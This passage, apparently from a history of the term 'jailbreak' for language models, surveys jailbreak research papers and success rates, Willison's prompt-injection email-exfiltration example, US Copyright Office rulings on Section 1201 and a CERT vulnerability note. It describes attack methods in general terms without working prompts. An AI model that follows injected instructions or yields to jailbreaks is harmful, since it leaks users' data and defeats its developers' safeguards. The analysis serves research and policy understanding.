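"Jailbroken" describes new attacks based on both principles. In one test of competing objectives, reversing the instructions in a successful prompt stopped it from producing any forbidden answers, which is decent evidence that those instructions had made the attack succeed. The new attacks succeeded every time against the models of mid-2023 on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. The paper concludes that making models bigger would not solve the problem, since a bigger model trained in the same way would still have conflicting objectives. Mowshowitz had reached a similar conclusion in ChatGPT's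 first week, but without identifying the mechanism.

To score the attacks, the researchers judged each response separately, marking it "Good Bot" if the model refused, "Bad Bot" if it gave an on-topic answer to the forbidden request, and "Unclear" otherwise. They avoided "success" and "failure" because the words could be confusing when a successful attack is a failed defence. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a confident but useless answer counted as "Bad Bot".

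The reference list of *Jailbroken* shows that the word came from online posts. It includes a Reddit post titled "New jailbreak based on virtual functions smuggle" and a tweet that begins "The new jailbreak is so fun". Academics continued to cite such posts. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard test for comparing attacks and defences, cites Mowshowitz's release-day post.

### From user to adversary

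On Reddit, someone who posted a DAN prompt was seen as a user annoyed by restrictions or just having fun, but *Do Anything Now* calls that person an "adversary". Its table of sources has a column for "adversarial" accounts, which total 803, and 632 of those had shared a jailbreak prompt only once. Liu and colleagues kept some of the older attitude, noting that developers and researchers use jailbreaks to explore a model's full potential, but they also wrote about attackers.

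Computer security researchers have good reason to talk about attackers, because to test a defence they have to specify what an attacker can do. Calling someone an attacker for that purpose need not be a moral judgement. *Jailbroken* also followed the field's customs by disclosing its results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publication and leaving out the strongest prompts.

Soon programs could also write jailbreak prompts. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one called PAIR, and mentions an evaluation of about 90 attacks that researchers had proposed between May 2023 and April 2024. A team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where several researchers from the 78-prompt study worked, built a model called Masterkey for the same purpose as PAIR. In the press, AI Business' *AI Jailbreaks* (2024) reported on Masterkey and used the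 security definition, explaining jailbreaking as hackers exploiting flaws in software.

When researchers took up the word, they changed who appeared to be threatened. In 2010 Apple had warned of damage to phones and networks, but many people still sympathized with owners who jailbroke their phones. In the research papers, the possible victims are people exposed to fraud, disinformation or leaks of personal data, and the developer is trying to protect them. The papers mostly leave out users whose harmless requests the model had refused. Yet OpenAI knew that such users existed. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes an early version that refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, and explains how OpenAI trained the model to answer.

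The success rates are also a poor measure of danger. In *Do Anything Now*, success rates across the six models were highest for political lobbying, at 0.855, and legal opinions, at 0.794. Both categories were included because OpenAI's policy restricted them. A chatbot that offers a legal opinion may be breaking a sensible rule, but that is a different sort of act from helping with malware. *Do Anything Now* measured how often models broke their developers' rules, and it would take a further argument to show that breaking those rules was harmful.

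The success rates also went out of date quickly. When the researchers tested the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But rewording 10% of the text in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. A low success rate for a list of known prompts could therefore simply mean that the developer had seen the list.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

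Researchers still define "jailbreak" in different ways. They disagree about whether someone has to disguise a request, whether the output has to be harmful and whether anyone has to intend harm.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives one of the strictest definitions. The attacker takes a harmful prompt, $P_{harm}$, that the model would normally refuse, and applies a transformation $T$ to get a jailbreak prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model then gives a response $R$. The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. The judge compares the response with the original prompt because the transformed prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

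On this definition, a model that answers a plainly worded harmful question has not been jailbroken, however bad the answer. A response that only breaks some other rule does not count either. *CCFC* (2025), a paper on defences, also describes a prohibited request in an innocent-looking context, but it counts any output that violates policy. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) requires only outputs that the model "is explicitly designed to refuse", which need not be harmful. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026) mentions both policy violations and harmful content, and still attributes jailbreaks to the two causes given in *Jailbroken*.

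A professor at Georgia Tech used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction. This counts as a jailbreak under the early definition of Li and colleagues, because the model evaded a restriction, but not under the definition in *SoK*, because the request wasn't harmful. Most of what people did with DAN would be similarly doubtful as jailbreaks.

Definitions also differ in how much access they give the attacker. *Jailbroken* limits the attacker to typing into the chat, without editing the system message or the earlier conversation. This excludes OpenAI's example from March 2023 and the staged conversation that extracted the Enron addresses, although the people who wrote about them considered both to be jailbreaks. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

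"Intent" is the most confusing of these conditions. *SoK* goes by the intent expressed in the request, regardless of why somebody typed it. A safety researcher who runs a thousand harmful questions through a model meets the condition as fully as a criminal does. Inie and colleagues, by contrast, used motive to separate red teaming from malicious attacks. *SoK*'s approach is probably the only practical one for an automated test, which has only the text of the request to go on.

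### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The word also became confused with "prompt injection". Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking in one place as a process that "employs prompt injection" to get around safety features. They may have got this from Learn Prompting, whose page on jailbreaking was the starting point for their categories. Sander Schulhoff, who wrote for that site, had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), he explained that a conversation on X had changed his mind. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, the conversation began when somebody questioned whether an attack using invisible text was really prompt injection. Simon Willison was among those who replied.

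Willison (2024) made the case at length a month later, on 5 March, in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", a post in his blog series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with text from somebody else. He had named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that mixes hostile input into a database command. He argued that an attack isn't prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are combined.

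Willison's main example was an assistant that can read and send its user's email. A stranger sends a message that tells the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them. If the assistant obeys, the user loses confidential data without doing anything wrong. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Willison thought the usual damage from jailbreaking was an embarrassing screenshot. The worst case was a model helping with a real crime, and in March 2024 he did not think he had heard of that happening.

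He insisted on the distinction for practical reasons. A company might buy a filter trained on jailbreak prompts and believe it was safe from prompt injection, although the email attack contains nothing such a filter would detect. People who disliked "censored" models were also dismissing prompt injection as part of the same argument, even though someone who wants a model with no refusals still doesn't want it to follow instructions in strangers' emails.

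Willison's practical case for separating jailbreaking from prompt injection is convincing, but the boundary is less clear than the title of his post suggests, as he acknowledged. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in hidden instructions, which the application joins to whatever the user types. A user who overrides those rules is jailbreaking the product through prompt injection. Willison's definition depends on how the application assembles its text, but his best argument for the distinction is about who gets hurt, and these two criteria sometimes lead to different classifications of the same attack.

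Willison doubted that he could still correct the usage, since words mean what people use them to mean, but he has had some success among specialists. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve others, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its subtitle refers to defences against "LLM jailbreaks and prompt injections", naming the two problems separately, as Willison wanted, but the researchers attacked both kinds of defence with the same general techniques. They broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

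## The word in law, official definitions and company policy

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks that had once worried iPhone owners. The exemption would let people get past the access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The Office had to decide whether a chatbot's safeguards count as digital locks. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, gave her view in October 2024 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a recommendation that compares jailbreaking a model with jailbreaking a phone.

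### A petition about bias

Weiss proposed no wording for the exemption and did not speak at the hearing, so others made most of the case, including HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The transcript of the April 2024 hearing, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), also lists Amit Elazari, head of the policy company OpenPolicy, and Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student who spoke for a group of academics. The Department of Justice's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of this kind of research.

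Security researchers already had an exemption. The supporters worried that it would not cover someone who got a model to discriminate by race, because that is not obviously a security flaw. So they asked for much more than Weiss had requested, and at first called the activity "alignment research". The academics preferred "trustworthiness", which they thought was broader and more common. In August 2024 the academics and the council told the Office that the new exemption should be "not limited to security or safety", according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

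The supporters also described jailbreaks in formal terms. The council wrote of inputs "designed to bypass generative AI system guardrails". But the studies they submitted as evidence used the slang freely. One was *Do Anything Now*, which brought the DAN prompts from Reddit into a federal copyright proceeding. Another was the paper on Masterkey, the program that writes jailbreak prompts.

The opponents were ACT (an association of app developers), a coalition called Joint Creators II, and two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The two licensing bodies feared that an exemption for AI systems would cover any television or disc player containing some AI. Joint Creators II complained that the supporters had not identified the digital locks they wanted to break. The licensing bodies added that getting past a guardrail gives a user no more access to a copyrighted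 work than before. Perlmutter took a similar position, although she was much more supportive of the research.

### Whose computer is it?

Perlmutter first narrowed the request. The supporters' evidence concerned ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and similar online services, which run on the provider's computers. Nobody had shown that researchers were in trouble for testing a model on their own machines. According to the main study the academics cited, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, where no company could close their accounts for testing them.

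In 2010, iPhone owners wanted to alter the copy of the software on a phone they had bought, but a ChatGPT user has no copy to alter. Supporters of the exemption had proposed to cover research on a "lawfully acquired device" or with the system owner's permission. Neither condition helped much, since a researcher with OpenAI's permission doesn't need an exemption.

It was also unclear which copyrighted work a jailbreaker would gain access to. Nobody had settled whether copyright protects a model, and users of an online service may never interact with the model directly, because other programs pass text between them. Perlmutter left these questions open.

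Perlmutter found that the research was probably lawful under copyright. She doubted that a company could make a case for infringement, and if one could, all four factors that courts weigh would favour fair use. A fair-use finding had been enough to win the phone exemption in 2010, but this time it made no difference, because she did not think Section 1201 prohibited the research.

### A lock with no key

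Under Section 1201, a measure "effectively controls access to a work" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is a typical example. Circumventing such a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. The supporters had to show that researchers were circumventing such measures, and they named three barriers.

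The first concerned researchers who, after a company bans them, sometimes return with a new credit card and phone number. Perlmutter agreed that a login is an access control, but said that someone who enters valid details has not bypassed it, even if the company does not want them back. Most district courts that had considered the question took the same view. Perlmutter added that she was not endorsing the practice.

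Rate limits, which cap how often a user can send requests, were an even weaker example. One way of "circumventing" them is to wait longer before trying again, which OpenAI's own documentation explains with sample code.

Perlmutter then turned to the remaining candidates, the safeguards themselves, which she sorted into filters, hidden instructions and training. She concluded that none of them controls access to a work, because users don't have to supply anything special to gain access. A "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters and produce an answer. The line between allowed and blocked requests is also blurred. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. A set of safeguards from the chipmaker Nvidia blocked 97–99% of harmful requests in a test of 200, but also blocked 2–5% of the helpful ones.

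An iPhone's signature check fits the statute much better than a chatbot's refusals do, because a program needs an acceptable signature to pass the check. Anyone with an account can use a chatbot, though it refuses some requests. Templarrr argued on LessWrong in March 2023 that nothing in the model was ever locked, and Perlmutter later reached a similar conclusion from the statute.

Perlmutter's second reason was that a jailbreak prompt would probably not circumvent the safeguards even if they were effective locks. It may defeat their purpose, but the system seems to process it like any other prompt, and the safeguards are still there afterwards. She wrote that the practice is "not analogous" to the jailbreaking in earlier proceedings. That meant getting into a device's operating system to run programs it would otherwise block, or to delete ones the owner could not otherwise remove. Jailbreak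 prompts, by contrast, are "adversarial prompts that are designed to elicit undesirable outputs" despite a model's training and without setting off its filters.

This second reason is less convincing than the first, because many attacks give a system input that it handles in its normal way. PwnageTool's forged signature, for example, went through the iPhone's ordinary check. The better distinction is that PwnageTool left altered software on the phone, while a prompt leaves none behind.

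Perlmutter also considered two harder cases. In the first, some researchers add apparently random text to a request. She thought this was the closest thing in the evidence to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that it impaired the training any more than a cleverly worded prompt did, or even an innocent prompt that happened to produce a forbidden answer. In the second, a customer fine-tunes a model by training it further on their own data. This can weaken the model's refusals, sometimes by accident, and she thought a measure that fails under ordinary use was unlikely to count as an effective control.

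### The dissent over hidden instructions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Office in these proceedings, supported an exemption. It agreed that neither opening new accounts nor getting around rate limits violated Section 1201, but it disagreed about one kind of jailbreaking. It thought a researcher circumvents a technological measure by using a jailbreak prompt to extract hidden instructions that a developer has trained a model not to reveal.

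This is a better example than most of the supporters' own, because the hidden instructions are an existing text that the company keeps from the user, whereas a forbidden answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. Perlmutter replied only briefly, referring back to her general reasoning about jailbreak prompts. That reasoning fits this case less well, since a model that gives some answer to most prompts may still withhold this text. One would still have to show that copyright protects the instructions and that training a model to withhold them amounts to a lock.

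As a fallback, the NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption broadly, arguing that a biased output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption.

### Why a refusal was good news

The Librarian of Congress adopted Perlmutter's advice in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The legal press reported the decision as a defeat, with headlines including Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

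Harley Geiger had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council. After the Office refused it, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that red-teamers had "cause to celebrate". The Office had refused because it did not think the law covered jailbreak prompts, and a researcher threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit could now cite that reasoning. Perlmutter had made a related argument that an exemption for researchers might imply that everyone else who used such prompts was breaking the law, when they probably were not.

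Geiger and Chopra slightly overstated the result. They listed prompt injection first among the techniques that the Office had cleared, but Perlmutter's discussion of safeguards covered only jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning. The difference matters in a case like Willison's email assistant, where the attacker takes a stranger's data. Perlmutter also qualified nearly everything by referring to the evidence before her, which she called thin in places, and a court could disagree with her.

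Geiger and Chopra said that after the refusal, researchers still had no safe harbour, a rule that protects them from liability if they act in good faith. Breaking encryption to study a model for bias probably still violated Section 1201. Other laws also applied, especially the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Justice Department had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under that act, but the policy might not cover work on bias or toxicity.

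### The terms of service

For most researchers, the most immediate risk comes from the company that runs the model. The U.S. Copyright Office found that the consequences of a jailbreak result from how the company interprets its terms of service, and the Office cannot exempt anyone from a contract. The Hacking Policy Council had described terms that forbid bypassing safety mechanisms, and bans that extend to a user's email address, IP address and credit card.

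The Masterkey researchers left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of their main study partly because repeated failed jailbreaks got their accounts suspended. Midjourney twice banned the co-author of an article about its image generator's tendency to reproduce copyrighted images. It also changed its terms to threaten "legal action or a permanent ban" against people who try to infringe copyright. The co-author opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

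Perlmutter pointed out that neither case involved a threat under Section 1201. The researchers could reasonably answer that a ban alone is discouraging, and that the risk of a lawsuit makes it worse. Some of them had already conceded in a paper that legal protection doesn't stop a company from suspending an account. Similarly, Apple could still refuse to honour a jailbroken phone's warranty after 2010.

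In January 2026, HackerOne tried to deal with the companies directly by publishing a voluntary framework meant to give outside researchers legal clarity, including those who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The framework can help only where a company agrees to it.

State legislators have mostly focused on developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None contained a safe harbour for researchers who use AI in security work. That work is different from attacking the model itself, but some of the same rules affect both. One Michigan bill would have large developers plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". This wording would cover a jailbroken model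 as well as one that had never refused, because it describes the harm and not how anyone got the model to help.

### Has the next round reopened the question?

Perlmutter invited the researchers to try again in the next triennial proceeding if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering their research. That proceeding began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office published its list of proposed exemptions on 28 October, grouped into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

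AI jailbreaking doesn't seem to be among the ten, though this isn't certain. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), names about six of them, including captioning, disc playback, video games and repair, and none of those concerns research on AI models. The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption. It also confirmed, over publishers' objections, that academics at nonprofit institutions may, within limits, break digital locks to compile AI training data.

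The Office is also still considering proposals about the older kind of jailbreaking, in which owners modify their own devices. One new proposal would let people jailbreak their smart televisions to remove the manufacturer's software that recognizes what they are watching.

### A jailbreak with a case number

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University publishes notes on software flaws, with sponsorship from the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 25 April 2025 it published note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The center listed eight services as affected by one of the jailbreaks and seven by the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

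In this note, a jailbreak is something people can discover, count and report. The center thanks the finder of each jailbreak by name and lists the affected vendors. The person who reported one of the two named it "Inception". The center used the word for something that exists whether or not anyone is using it, much as a security researcher would speak of a bug, while Alicemazzy's tweet of December 2022 had used it for something people were doing.

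The center called both jailbreaks "low severity on their own", but it was concerned that nearly the same wording worked on so many companies' models, and took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. It warned that people could use the jailbreaks to get instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, disagreed with the classification. It replied that the model had invented the supposed internal settings in the example, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek used the word "traditional" although "jailbreak" had been applied to language models for less than two and a half years. DeepSeek's entry in the vendor list reads "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although the center named DeepSeek among the affected services on the same page. The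 other six companies' entries contain no statement.

DeepSeek was right that leaking a company's secrets is a different failure from answering a forbidden question, but "traditional" is a poor reason to think a problem is minor. If one piece of text gets past the safeguards of eight services, the cause can hardly be one user's cleverness or one company's carelessness. The center said that vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, as they would for a vulnerability.

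The note doesn't contradict the Copyright Office's finding. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, so a safeguard that protects no such work can fall outside it and still be worth fixing. The two bodies used the same word for different purposes. The Office did not treat something as circumvention just because it was called a jailbreak, while the center used the word to name a security problem.

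### The dictionary

In May 2026, Merriam-Webster's entry for *jailbreak* had no AI sense. It defined the noun only as "a forcible escape from jail", with a first known use in 1910. It dated the verb to 2007 and defined it as "to remove built-in limitations from (an electronic device, such as a cell phone)". The CERT note uses the word as a noun, but not for an escape from jail, so neither definition covers it. The verb definition doesn't quite fit ChatGPT either, because ChatGPT is not a device.

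The AI sense did appear in one of Merriam-Webster's example sentences for the verb, which software collects from recent writing on the web. The sentence, from the website Literary Hub and dated 21 November 2025, was about the ability "to jailbreak with adversarial poems". The dictionary labels the verb transitive, meaning that it needs an object, but this sentence gives none. The software had also put a sentence about prison escapes under the verb, so its choices are weak evidence of what the editors think.
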